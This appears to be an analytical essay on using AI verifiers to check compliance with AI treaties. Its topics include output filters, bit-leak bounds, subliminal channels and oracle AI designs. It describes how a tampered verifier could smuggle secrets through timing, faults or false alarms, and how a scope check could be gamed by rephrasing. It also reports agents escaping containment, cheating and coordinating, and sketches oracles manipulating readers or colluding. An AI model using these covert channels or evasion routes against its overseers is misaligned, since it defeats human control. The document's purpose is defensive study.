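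Some rules are hard to turn into fixed questions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how states could enforce a ban on certain AI research. One proposal is for an AI to review all code at high-risk organisations and output only findings relevant to compliance, for example that a program implements a novel training algorithm. But novelty depends on what researchers already know, which changes every week. The parties could replace "novel" with "not on the following dated list of algorithms", but the reviewer would then flag every trivial variation. Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty would ban, and until someone settles that, nobody can write the question. Scher also points out that inspectors would need to know that the right review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI.

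### Agreeing on the model, the prompt and the limits

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a general form of such arrangements, called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the input and output. For the two millionaires, the model might be Google's open Gemma. The prompt asks which of two numbers is bigger, the input must be two 32-bit integers, and the output must be "first" or "second". The environment must keep nothing between uses, and information may enter or leave only by agreed routes. The millionaires example is only an illustration, and Shumailov and colleagues intend the design for messier material.

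In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business keeps its privacy promises, such as never storing passwords unencrypted, but the business doesn't want to expose its code. The two agree on a model and build a fixed prompt into the system. Under this prompt, the model is to output YES only if the business stores private user data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The model can read the business's code and database but can't change them. It may output only YES or NO, and a YES goes to both parties.

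This prompt is narrow in form, but its wording leaves much open to interpretation. It is about danger to customers, while the promise was about unencrypted passwords. A business that encrypts its passwords with an outdated method has kept the promise but might still get a YES. A tighter prompt would be "Does any part of the code write a password to storage without encrypting it?"

In cryptography, parties with private data x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> compute an answer y = F(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>), where the function F is specified exactly. In a Trusted Capable Model Environment, F is the model's interpretation of the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are therefore weaker than mathematical proof, and that this is partly inherent because ordinary language is too imprecise to specify a single F.

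They also tried a small experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it 1,000 random networks of coloured points and asked whether any two connected points shared a colour. It judged only 35 per cent of the networks correctly. Current models are much stronger, so that figure no longer matters, but the researchers noticed that the model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the check. A and B follow the same principle when they use ordinary software for fingerprints and the language model only for code that someone has to interpret.

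### A signed plan with a scope check

The auditor-in-a-box prototype of 2026 implements this kind of agreement in software. Its users write a plan, which is a diagram of connected steps that specifies the inputs, the processing and the outputs. Each step is either Python code or a prompt for a named open model. Both parties sign the diagram and every step in it. The designers expect people to negotiate plans much like contracts, by exchanging drafts, and think negotiators will need tools that show how a prompt behaves on data neither side has seen.

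In the designers' main example, an AI company wants to monitor a customer's conversations for misuse. The customer's messages and the company's monitoring query enter the enclave, and the plan runs as follows:

1. A scope check compares the query with the company's published monitoring policy and outputs VALID or INVALID. After INVALID, nothing else runs.
2. A language model applies the approved query to the messages.
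3. Ordinary code looks for personal details in the result and blocks results that concern too few people to keep them anonymous.
4. A last check compares the result with the policy, and the company receives it only if it passes.

The scope check exists because a new description can turn a weapons classifier into one for political views. Customers normally cannot see the description, so they have only the company's promise. Attestation alone would not help them much, because if the program treats the description as data that arrives later, its fingerprint stays the same when someone swaps the description. The plan therefore has to contain either the description itself or a step that tests it.

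A scope check also lets the company keep its exact query secret. A customer who knew the wording could run the same open model at home and practise until a harmful conversation passed. Baker and colleagues consider secret tests for the same reason. They argue that a checked party could accept tests it cannot read, provided the program releases very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", and restricts what the tests can access. They suggest the best approach may be to make some details public and keep others confidential.

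But a policy leaves more room for interpretation than a list of questions, and in this plan a language model decides what the policy allows. Suppose the policy permits monitoring for plans of violence. A company that wanted to find political organisers could ask for conversations about protests that might turn violent, and keep rephrasing the request until the check returned VALID. Two governments would have plenty of staff to try rephrasings, so a literal list of questions seems safer for them. They could still keep some things secret, such as the trial jobs each side uses to test whether the verifier works.

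### Programs, people and AI agents

Baker and colleagues compare three ways of testing a checked party's claims.

| Method | What it does well | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded tests | Programmers specify all the analysis in advance, so nothing depends on an auditor. | The programmers need great foresight. Rules on how the checked party formats its data can help. |
| Human auditors | They design new tests in response to what they find. | They learn secrets along the way. The parties can limit how much auditors receive, or physically isolate volunteers. |
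| AI auditors | They also design new tests, and an operator can wipe their memory afterwards. | In 2025 it was unclear when they would be capable and reliable enough. They also raise logistical and security problems. |

Baker and colleagues describe a spectrum of how much information auditors receive between tests, from a single yes or no about compliance to as much as the auditors want.

A verifier with fixed questions falls between a hard-coded test and an AI auditor. It can read a script that no programmer anticipated, but it cannot seek more evidence. If the script refers to a file that is missing from the record, an AI auditor would request the file, while the fixed-question verifier can only answer "cannot tell". Rowstron's experiment suggests that limited capability is less of an obstacle to using an AI auditor than it was in 2025, at least for reading code. The stronger reason not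 to use a free-ranging AI auditor is that the parties cannot know beforehand what it will look at.

The auditor-in-a-box proposal combines people with fixed questions. An independent evaluator spends time inside an AI company with access to its data and part of its code, works out what is worth asking, and turns one such question into a signed plan that might release one bit a week. The evaluator returns periodically to confirm that the plan still runs on the company's real systems and to look for new questions. This is attractive for companies, which already host outside evaluators. It would be much harder for A and B, since neither would want the other's experts searching its code for questions.

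### Numbers invite gaming and words need judgement

A and B could avoid language models by asking only numerical questions. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. A machine can check the total without interpreting anything, but the total may have little to do with the rule's goal, such as preventing harmful capabilities. A developer could stop just below the limit and improve the model in ways the rule doesn't count, such as by using better training data. The plutonium threshold in a warhead attribute test has the same weakness. Baker and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds and regular reassessment. Cankaya expects such totals to be too coarse to expose covert AI development.

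A question in ordinary language can stay closer to the goal, but the AI verifier has to work out how it applies to each case. Question 3, for example, is about whether a job secretly trains a model. Many weather simulations contain a small component that adjusts itself to past observations. If the parties never discussed whether this counts as training, the verifier's answer settles the matter, and its successor may give a different answer. Vague words make the answers less consistent, as Rowstron's tests showed for questions about code quality.

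Cankaya similarly distinguishes checking whether a model is on an agreed list, which is "unambiguous and deterministic", from deciding whether a model's output is evidence of a forbidden use, which takes judgement. A and B can use deterministic checks as much as possible, but some jobs will always need interpretation. For those, the worked examples in the signed file help by replacing some of the model's judgement with the parties' own.

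### Instruments that report only what is on the list

Inspectors already work with closed lists in chemical and nuclear-test verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists, or "schedules", toxic agents and their ingredients. At certain industrial plants, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) take samples "to check for the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals", according to the treaty text in the OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. This question is well made because it concerns something physically measurable, covers a finite list and has an answer for each entry.

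The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* explains how inspectors answer it. Their main instrument separates a mixture into its components and records a pattern of masses for each. Software then compares these patterns with an approved database of more than 5,000 compounds. Normally an analyst can also search large commercial libraries, which would identify many of a company's ordinary products. Some companies therefore insist on a "restricted" mode that blocks these libraries.

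The restriction has drawbacks. Analysts may be unable to identify everything in a sample, and the database may lack the chemical that a plant is making illegally. The OPCW updates the database each year, but new entries take time because, under the rules of the OPCW (2023), a group of experts must validate the data, the Director-General must propose it and the organisation's Council must approve it. Routine inspections are limited to the database, and investigators may look for any chemical only when they respond to a serious allegation, such as an alleged chemical attack in Syria.

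Inspections for nuclear tests raise the same issue. An underground explosion that vents leaves radioactive isotopes on the ground. A good gamma-ray detector can identify them, but it may also reveal secrets unrelated to testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty therefore lets an inspected state restrict the measurements. *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System Development* (Caffrey, Egger and colleagues, 2015) describes an instrument that measures the full spectrum, hides it from the operator and displays a bar for each of 17 agreed isotopes. It also shows three harmless background signals that occur naturally almost everywhere, so that inspectors can see that it is working. An AI verifier could similarly include in each batch a few jobs whose correct answers both sides already know.

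Osiris also has rules for borderline cases written into its program. Rhodium-106, which is on the list, gives off a gamma ray at 621.9 kiloelectronvolts, and iodine-132 gives off one at 621.2, too close to separate reliably. So the software does not report rhodium when it finds strong signs of iodine. This rule will sometimes hide real rhodium, but everyone can know it beforehand.

*Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Measurement* (Warren and Milbrath, 2017) describes how two American laboratories tested instruments like this. They defined scenarios that would and would not break the treaty, then independently produced spectra to match. Across the test spectra, Osiris detected 98.1 per cent of the listed isotopes that were present and falsely reported 3.8 per cent of those that were absent. If such errors were independent, Osiris would still falsely report at least one isotope about half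 the time at a site with none of the 17. Inspectors would have to look for a pattern of several isotopes, much as A and B need a sensible rule for combining 3,000 results. The figures may also overstate the instrument's accuracy, because Caffrey and colleagues compared it with an expert whose software used the same methods for finding peaks, so a mistake common to both would not count as an error.

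The history of Osiris also illustrates creep. Its makers adapted software for chemical weapons inspections by removing the references to chemical agents, adding a new library of isotopes and adjusting the analysis. The reuse was sensible, but adding an eighteenth isotope would take even less effort. The team also planned to remove the commercial detector's small computer, which could display the whole spectrum.

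None of this equipment has been used in a real dispute. The treaty has not entered into force, and states cannot request inspections until it does (Oleson, *On-site inspections*, 2015). Inspectors used the Osiris detector in a 2014 exercise in Jordan, and in 2025 the treaty's organisation was reviewing its radiation equipment for another exercise, according to *Radionuclide Techniques readiness to support the On-Site Inspection Team Functionality* (2025). The chemical inspectors' restricted mode is therefore better evidence that states and companies will accept a closed list in practice.

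### The case for recording first and asking later

Cankaya proposes nearly the opposite of fixing the questions, summarised as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The system should record enough to identify every run of a model, and the parties should decide later what to look for. One reason is that the rules will change, and another is that cheats adapt. A state can build a copy of the verifier, try out tricks in private and use only those that work. Against a fixed test, one good trick works indefinitely. If inspectors can re-examine old records with new software, the cheat has to defeat programs that nobody has written yet. If each new version of the software had an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting a particular trick, five versions would expose it with a probability of about 67 per cent.

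In Cankaya's proposal, only the sealed evaluation environment would be programmable. The owner, the rival and a third party would each have a trusted computer there, on which the parties could run whatever screening software they liked, including AI inspectors. The devices that record network traffic would have fixed circuits that never interpret the content.

Nuclear-test specialists faced a similar choice in the 1990s. *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compares two options. The instrument can record the whole spectrum and limit what it reports, or it can cut the spectrum down before recording it. Aviv (2017), in *A method for applying measurement restrictions in a HPGe detector*, describes the need to balance security against reliable data. Osiris records the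 whole spectrum, which makes its measurements more accurate. To measure caesium-137 and iodine-132 accurately, its software also has to fit a nearby peak from antimony-125, which is not on the list of permitted isotopes. Discarding all unlisted signals would therefore make the listed measurements worse. The raw data could leak, however, so Caffrey and colleagues planned to encrypt it.

Single-purpose hardware works best for tests that are hard to cheat. Comparing a model's fingerprint with a list is such a test, because a forger would have to find a different file with the same fingerprint, which good hash functions make practically impossible. A and B could therefore build question 1 into a simple circuit that nobody can repurpose without opening the box. Cankaya's argument for programmable software is convincing for questions 2 and 3, because programmers will keep finding new ways to disguise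 a model, and a test that A and B fixed this year would become steadily easier to beat.

The questions about a record can still be fixed when the record is created. Because cheats adapt, there is reason to improve the test for an existing question and run the improved test on old records. Changes in the rules are a reason to add new questions, but these need not apply to records that a state created under the old list. If they did, A would have to decide what to run today without knowing what B might be entitled to ask about it in five years. The chemical inspectors' database works in a similar way. A new entry helps instruments recognise a chemical that the treaty already covers, but it does not extend the treaty to other chemicals.

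A and B could enforce part of this mechanically. Cankaya notes that very simple hardware can check whether both sides have signed a program before a more powerful machine runs it. The same hardware could reject any question dated later than the record. It could not detect whether an "improved" test for hidden models also picks out, for example, military simulations, so experts on both sides would have to read each new test and try it on sample jobs before they signed.

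## Limiting the answer to a few bits

Fixed questions control what an AI verifier looks for, but a faulty or tampered model might still put something else in its reply. A small filter after the model limits the damage by passing only answers from a short list.

### How much one answer can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A machine that can release only *N* different answers leaks at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits per release, because two sets of records that produce the same answer look identical from outside. The most that any machine can do is sort all possible sets of records into *N* piles and announce which pile the real one is in. Over *k* releases it can produce *N<sup>k</sup>* different sequences of answers, so the total leak is at most

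log<sub>2</sub>(*N<sup>k</sup>*) = *k* log<sub>2</sub> *N*

This argument holds for any model, even one that misread the question or one that a rival rewrote to steal secrets.

The verifier that states A and B share gives one of three answers each week, so it leaks at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.585, bits about each state per week, which is about 82 bits a year. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each is 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, and stealing it through the weekly answer would take about 190 billion years. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take 162 weeks, just over three years.

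The same arithmetic applies to B's paragraph of explanation. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that one token of a typical model's output could carry at most about 17 bits, since the model picks each token from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000. An explanation of 600 tokens could therefore carry about 10,000 bits, more than a century of three-way answers. The parties could rerun the model with the same random seed and compare the texts. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would still leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token, because small differences in hardware arithmetic make some mismatches normal, though newer software may push this close to zero. But a rerun wouldn't expose a model that someone has trained to hide secrets in its wording, since it would reproduce the same words.

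The branch of computer science that measures such leaks is quantitative information flow. Its best-known measure is mutual information:

I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y)

Here S is the secret and Y is the released answer. H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the secret, in bits, before seeing the answer, and H(S | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The difference cannot exceed log<sub>2</sub> *N*.

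This measure of leakage is an average, so a lucky observer can learn more. Suppose a machine holds one of 1,024 equally likely codes and answers "yes" only if the code is number 7. The answer leaks about 0.01 bits on average, but an observer who gets a "yes" learns the whole code, which is 10 bits. For this reason, researchers also measure how much an answer improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. An answer chosen from *N* possibilities can multiply that chance by at most *N*. In this example there are two possible answers, and the chance doubles from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024.

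### Small leaks that matter

Some valuable secrets are very short. One bit is enough to reveal whether A is training a model to break codes, and B might value that bit more than a terabyte of A's customer logs. Cankaya warns that even fewer than ten bits can matter when the checking party controls machines that work on the other side's weights, training data and customer data.

The danger grows if the checking party can choose its questions freely. Each yes-or-no question can halve the remaining possibilities, so B could find out which of a million customers ran a job in 20 questions. It would ask whether the customer is in the first half of an alphabetical list, then halve the remaining names in the same way until one is left. Rowstron describes a questioner who reads a secret key of *L* bits in *L* questions by asking whether each bit in turn is 1. Every answer is true and on the permitted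 list. Fixed questions prevent this as long as the model answers honestly, and the short answer set limits how much leaks if it doesn't.

### Many harmless answers

Answers can also reveal more together than any of them does alone. Suppose a database records which of four employees, Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora, have a security clearance, and it reports only totals for groups of three:

| Group | Number with a clearance |
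|---|---:|
| Ann, Ben, Carl | 2 |
| Ann, Ben, Dora | 1 |
| Ann, Carl, Dora | 1 |
| Ben, Carl, Dora | 2 |

No single total reveals anyone's status, but combining all four does. Each person appears in three of the groups, so the four totals add up to three times the number of people with a clearance. The sum is 6, so two people have one. The total for Ann, Ben and Carl is 2, so Dora has none, and the same subtraction gives the status of the other three.

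A little random error in each total does not always prevent this, though curators of public statistics used to hope it would. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error is needed. As *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) explains, they treated a database as a string of *n* zeros and ones, and let an attacker ask how many ones there are in any chosen subset. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) states that, for random subsets, a database is not private if it answers on the order of *n* log *n* such questions with errors much smaller than √*n*. For 10,000 records, that means roughly 100,000 questions and errors well below 100. The attacker uses a computer to find the set of records that fits all the released totals with the least overall error. Some random errors are positive and others negative, so a set that differs greatly from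 the true one will fit worse.

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports an attack of this kind on Aircloak's commercial system Diffix, which added noise to its answers, using data from the Aircloak Challenge. The attackers divided the records they wanted into four ranges of client numbers, asked 3,500 questions about each range, and recovered all four perfectly. Their main difficulty was getting Diffix to accept questions about random subsets of rows, which a system with fixed questions would have refused.

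A and B could still recreate the problem through their random samples. Suppose they replaced the three answers with the number of flagged jobs, from 0 to 3,000, which would raise the limit to 11.6 bits a week. If B picks the records by their hashes, as in Cankaya's design, it knows which ones are in each sample. B has nothing to subtract as long as every sample contains only new jobs. But if the parties also re-examined old records in fresh random samples, the samples would overlap, and B could compare the totals to gradually work out which jobs the verifier had flagged.

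*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* stresses that many different databases may fit the same published totals, so an attacker trying to reconstruct the data can't always identify the right one. Some ambiguity is unavoidable when the answers contain too few bits to distinguish every possible database. For example, a year of weekly checks covers 156,000 jobs, and 82 bits cannot distinguish all the ways the verifier might have flagged them. But individual records may still be exposed. If the total for Ann, Ben and Carl had been 3, that would have revealed the status of all three, even though Dora's remained unknown.

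### Query budgets

A query budget caps the number of answers. In Rowstron's prototype, the checked party starts each session by signing a ticket that states how many questions the checking party may ask, for instance 40. The ticket also limits how many times the AI auditor may request files or searches for each question, for instance to 50. The auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer carries at most 2 bits and a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80. Rowstron concludes that a questioner could not reconstruct a 256-bit key.

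That is right for one session, but four sessions allow 320 bits. The budget therefore has to cover all sessions combined, for any group of questioners who might pool their answers. The auditor can't keep this count because it retains nothing between sessions, but the checked party can because it issues the tickets.

Budgets also restrict honest questioners. When Rowstron had the system audit its own code, each broad question, such as whether the code implements the design in the paper, took five to ten smaller ones. A budget of 40 questions would therefore cover four to eight broad ones.

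A and B have an easier task because their timetable already limits them to 52 answers a year. If they also allow ten repeat checks, the yearly limit rises from 82 bits to about 98. Appeals should count toward the same limit, because each appeal produces another answer.

### What the count leaves out

For the bound to hold, *N* has to count every outcome an observer can distinguish, not just the words on the list. If the weekly answer could arrive at any minute of the day, its timing would carry up to 10.5 bits, far more than the answer itself. A tampered verifier that used both could send the 256-bit key in 22 weeks instead of 162.

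Response times can also leak information, even without any tampering. In Rowstron's tests, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer, and the slowest were generally those for which the auditor made the most file system requests. A questioner who timed the answers could learn something about the size or layout of the code. Rowstron points out that when the model runs remotely, random network delays hide some of this. These delays offer weak protection against anyone who can repeat a question, because they average out.

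A missing answer also conveys information. If the verifier sometimes stays silent, A and B have four possible results a week, and the limit rises to 2 bits. Deliberate faults can leak information in the same way. In Cankaya's design, machines belonging to several parties must agree before any result leaves. A malicious machine can give a wrong result so that the comparison fails and nothing comes out, which leaks one bit each time.

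The timing of a failure may carry more information than the failure itself. Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much for a data centre whose owner wants to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. With 200,000 chips, about 96 a day would fail for ordinary reasons. If each failure cuts off a response at one of 8,000 possible points, the choice of point can carry 13 bits, and the owner could send about 1,000 bits a day disguised as ordinary failures.

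False alarms can also be used to send information. For example, a rigged model could answer "not compliant" whenever the other side uses a certain training technique. No output filter can catch this, because "not compliant" is one of the permitted answers.

Each answer needs proof that it is genuine, and this proof can be much longer than the answer. Rowstron's limit of 80 bits covers only the verdicts. The checking party also receives a signed certificate for each question and an encrypted copy of the full audit log, which it cannot open without the checked party's help. If the auditor's software were dishonest, the certificates or the log could carry extra information, so the design relies on both sides having inspected that software.

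### Simmons and the missile silos

While working on treaty verification, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that signatures can hide messages. In 1978, according to his paper *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

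ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the story in more detail. Trucks would constantly move 100 missiles, along with dummy loads, among the 1,000 sites. Each site would have a sealed unit containing missile sensors and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When the Soviets sent a query, the unit would report "missile" or "no missile" with a checksum to prove the report was genuine. Only the Americans would know which unit was at which site. If more than 100 units reported a missile, the United States had broken the agreement.

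Simmons realised that the Soviet module could hide extra information in the checksum. Ten bits could identify one silo among 1,000, and the Soviets would then know where to aim. The National Security Agency, which had helped to develop the scheme, accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the scheme, apparently because of its cost. Some of the background is doubtful. A reader of the ScienceBlogs account objected that the SALT II treaty did not require cuts to Minuteman missiles, and suggested that Simmons might have confused them with the later MX.

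The general problem came from proposals to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. A sensor on the host's territory has to send readings that the inspector knows are genuine, but the host wants to read every message to make sure it contains nothing else. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the usual solution. The sensor encrypts each reading with a secret key, and the host holds a second key that can decrypt messages but cannot create them. The host decrypts the message, sees the expected reading and passes it on.

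The simplest hidden channel uses a cipher with two secret encryption keys, though the host believes there is only one. The two keys encrypt the same reading differently, but the host's key decrypts both versions to that reading. The sensor uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The inspector knows both keys and can tell which one the sensor used, while the host sees a correct reading every time. Simmons named this a subliminal channel.

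In this early version, each hidden bit removed one bit of protection against forgery. Suppose a genuine message must end in 16 zero bits once decrypted, so that a random forgery passes one time in 65,536. If the sensor hides 10 bits in each message, only 6 bits of protection remain, and a random forgery passes one time in 64.

Digital signatures removed this drawback. Many signature methods require the signer to choose a fresh random number each time. A dishonest signer can instead choose a number that contains a message, and the signature will still pass every public check. Simmons reported that by 1998 the most popular methods could potentially conceal a couple of hundred bits per signature. For A and B, a single signature could carry as much as two years of weekly answers.

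### Cleaning the outgoing signal

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed that the host should act as an "active warden", altering messages as well as reading them. The sender proves that a message is genuine by answering a series of random questions from the receiver. The warden multiplies the numbers in the sender's replies by random numbers of its own, chosen so that the receiver's check still works. This scrambles any pattern the sender has hidden. The receiver doesn't have to trust the warden to be truthful, because the warden can't forge a valid proof. The sender can still send one bit by breaking off the exchange, but the warden will notice.

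A verifier with three possible answers may not need anything so elaborate. Some signature methods allow only one valid signature for each message, so a dishonest signer can't choose between signatures. The message should also have a fixed length and contain only the date of the check and the answer.

The filter that chooses this message can be a very short program. If the model's output is exactly "compliant" or "not compliant", the filter passes it on. Anything else, including an essay, an error or no output, becomes "cannot tell", so crashes and refusals do not add a fourth result. Rowstron's prototype has a similar filter, hard-coded to accept four words, which works regardless of what a questioner persuades the model to write. A model that can release only a fixed word also has little chance to influence its readers.

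Answers need a fixed release schedule. A and B's filter could hold every answer until noon on Monday, even if the model finished on Saturday. Rowstron suggests making every reply take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not implement this. At that rate, a session of 40 questions would take more than 13 hours. The delay would be tedious for an auditor who chooses each question based on the last answer, but it wouldn't matter for a weekly check.

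A transmitter could also leak a hidden message through slight changes to the light it sends down an optical fibre, even if the digital content is correct. In Cankaya's design, the owner's equipment removes such changes by converting the light to an electrical signal and sending it on as new light. To let the checking party detect any change the owner makes to the answer on the way, a glass splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the checking party's device, which compares it with the original.

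Cankaya and colleagues apply the same idea to all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, where there is much more to clean. Their proposed gateway collects packets in 10-millisecond windows. On a fast link, the number of packets in one window could carry 19 bits, and their order could carry far more, so the gateway fixes both. It also overwrites fields that senders can normally set freely. Some of these fields must be random for security, and neither side can be allowed to pick the values. Each side therefore commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose honestly.

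Nobody has built this gateway yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The output of an AI verifier that sends one short message a week should be much easier to clean than that of a data centre.

### A budget for faults and alarms

Filters and schedules cannot stop a verifier from choosing the wrong answer from the list. To limit how often this happens without consequences, Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a fault rate above which they start to suspect the machine.

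Such a limit reduces the leak considerably. Suppose that more than two weeks a year with an unexplained answer other than "compliant" lead to an inspection of the verifier. A tampered machine that wants to stay hidden can disturb no week, one week or two weeks, and can give either of the other two answers each time. The number of ways to do this is

1 + (52 × 2) + (1,326 × 4) = 5,409

where 1,326 is the number of ways to pick two weeks out of 52. This comes to about 12 bits a year instead of 82, and the 256-bit key would take more than 20 years.

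The saving could make room for more useful answers. Cankaya would let a report of non-compliance identify the suspicious records by their hashes, which would give B something specific to raise with A. Naming one job out of 3,000 would raise the yearly limit from 82 bits to about 600. With at most two disturbed weeks, the limit would be only about 33 bits.

If A and B used their fault budget to ignore two "not compliant" answers every year, A could break the rule in two weeks of each year without risk. They should follow up every alarm with the state concerned, and use the budget only to decide when to examine the machine as well. Cankaya expects investigations to proceed through increasing levels of disclosure until the parties can attribute the problem to error or malice. A state that wanted to see more of its rival's records could therefore gain from causing false alarms, so the parties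 need to agree beforehand on what each level reveals.

As another defence, Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding fake failures that outsiders cannot distinguish from real ones. A and B could have the filter replace a few randomly chosen answers a year with "cannot tell". B would lose those checks, but the replacements would also keep B from being sure that a "cannot tell" came from the model.

Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit from leaving a data centre is probably futile. Cankaya is stricter about the sealed environment where the checking party's machines read the records, and notes that it might fill only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre. A can also make any bits that do leak less useful. It can remove encryption keys from its logs before the verifier reads them, and replace its keys every year, so that an attacker who had collected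 82 bits of a key would have to start again. Neither measure protects a secret that is only one bit long. If the records show that A has a secret code-breaking project, a tampered verifier could reveal this to B with a single false alarm.

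## Keeping the verifier from acting on its own

A filter on the verifier's output limits what leaves the machine, but not what the machine does before it answers or what happens as a result of its answer. In September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio reviewed several months of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. A verifier can do its job with much less freedom than those agents had.

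### Six powers

The table lists six powers that the parties could give a verifier, from the mildest to the most dangerous.

| Power | What it adds to detection | What it adds to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a supplied file | The verifier can find violations that are visible in the record. | It can misjudge the file, which may contain text meant to mislead it. |
| Request further files | It can follow a script to the weights or data that the script loads. | It reads more secrets, and its requests show the checked party what it suspects. |
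| Choose the next question | It can pursue a suspicion that no negotiator anticipated. | Nobody knows beforehand what it will examine, and a series of well-chosen questions can extract a secret. |
| Run code | It can watch what a disguised program does. | The program may attack the machine that runs it. |
| Contact people | It can ask an engineer to explain an odd job. | It can deceive or pressure them, and its messages bypass the output filter. |
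| Trigger a penalty | Nothing directly, though a violation ends sooner. | A false alarm does harm before anyone has reviewed it. |

States A and B should grant the verifier no power beyond the second, and should grant that one only in a restricted form. For example, a script in a sampled job might load a file called "rainfall". If the verifier can open that file too, it may notice that the numbers have the size and layout of model weights.

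The verifier can do this without sending requests to A's live systems. For each sampled job, A can copy the script and every file it loaded into a closed folder in the sealed environment. The environment checks the copies against the fingerprints A handed over earlier. The verifier may open any files in the folder, up to perhaps 50 per job, and A does not see which ones.

Of the remaining powers, running code is the easiest to justify. Running the job would show whether the "rainfall" behaves like a model. But a program that A wrote would then be running on a machine that B relies on, and A might use it to take over the machine. It would be safer for a separate, isolated computer to rerun sampled jobs by a fixed procedure and add the log to the folder. The verifier would then get the evidence without deciding what to run.

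### AI systems that only answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges". One difficulty is that people act on answers, so a system with a stake in what happens next can choose an answer for its effects.

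Suppose A and B ask their verifier whether A will break the agreement next month. If it answers yes, B may prepare to withdraw, and A may notice and withdraw first. The forecast would then come true because the verifier made it. Rewarding the verifier for accurate forecasts could therefore teach it to provoke violations, even with one-word answers.

The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* describes a system that must rid a patient of a disease. The system reports that the patient will soon die in terrible pain. The report drives the patient to a painful death, which makes the report accurate and eliminates the disease. One reply is that a tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it, so it would not tailor the presentation to make the answer true. A verifier with three permitted answers has almost no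 control over presentation, but it still controls which answer it gives.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to remain safe even if the oracle is extremely intelligent and wants to escape. The paper assumes that at least one possible message would persuade people to release the oracle.

The first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. The designers ask for some quantity F, such as a company's profit in three months. The oracle gives an answer *o*. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the true value of F and scores the answer. In all other cases, the designers shut the oracle down with no reward before they read what it wrote. One suitable reward is

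R = −I<sub>E</sub> (F − *o*)²

where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by giving the average value of F that it expects in a world where nobody reads its answer. Since *o* cannot influence F in that world, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

They tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read the forecast, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts could instead have forecast 10.5 and been exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is somewhat less accurate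 about the real world, but it is not rewarded for pushing the world toward its forecasts.

Later work refined the idea. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used diagrams of cause and effect to show that the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) described a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

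The second design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. The filter on A and B's verifier works the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the oracle must be rewarded for each answer separately. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. The same can happen with two oracles. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

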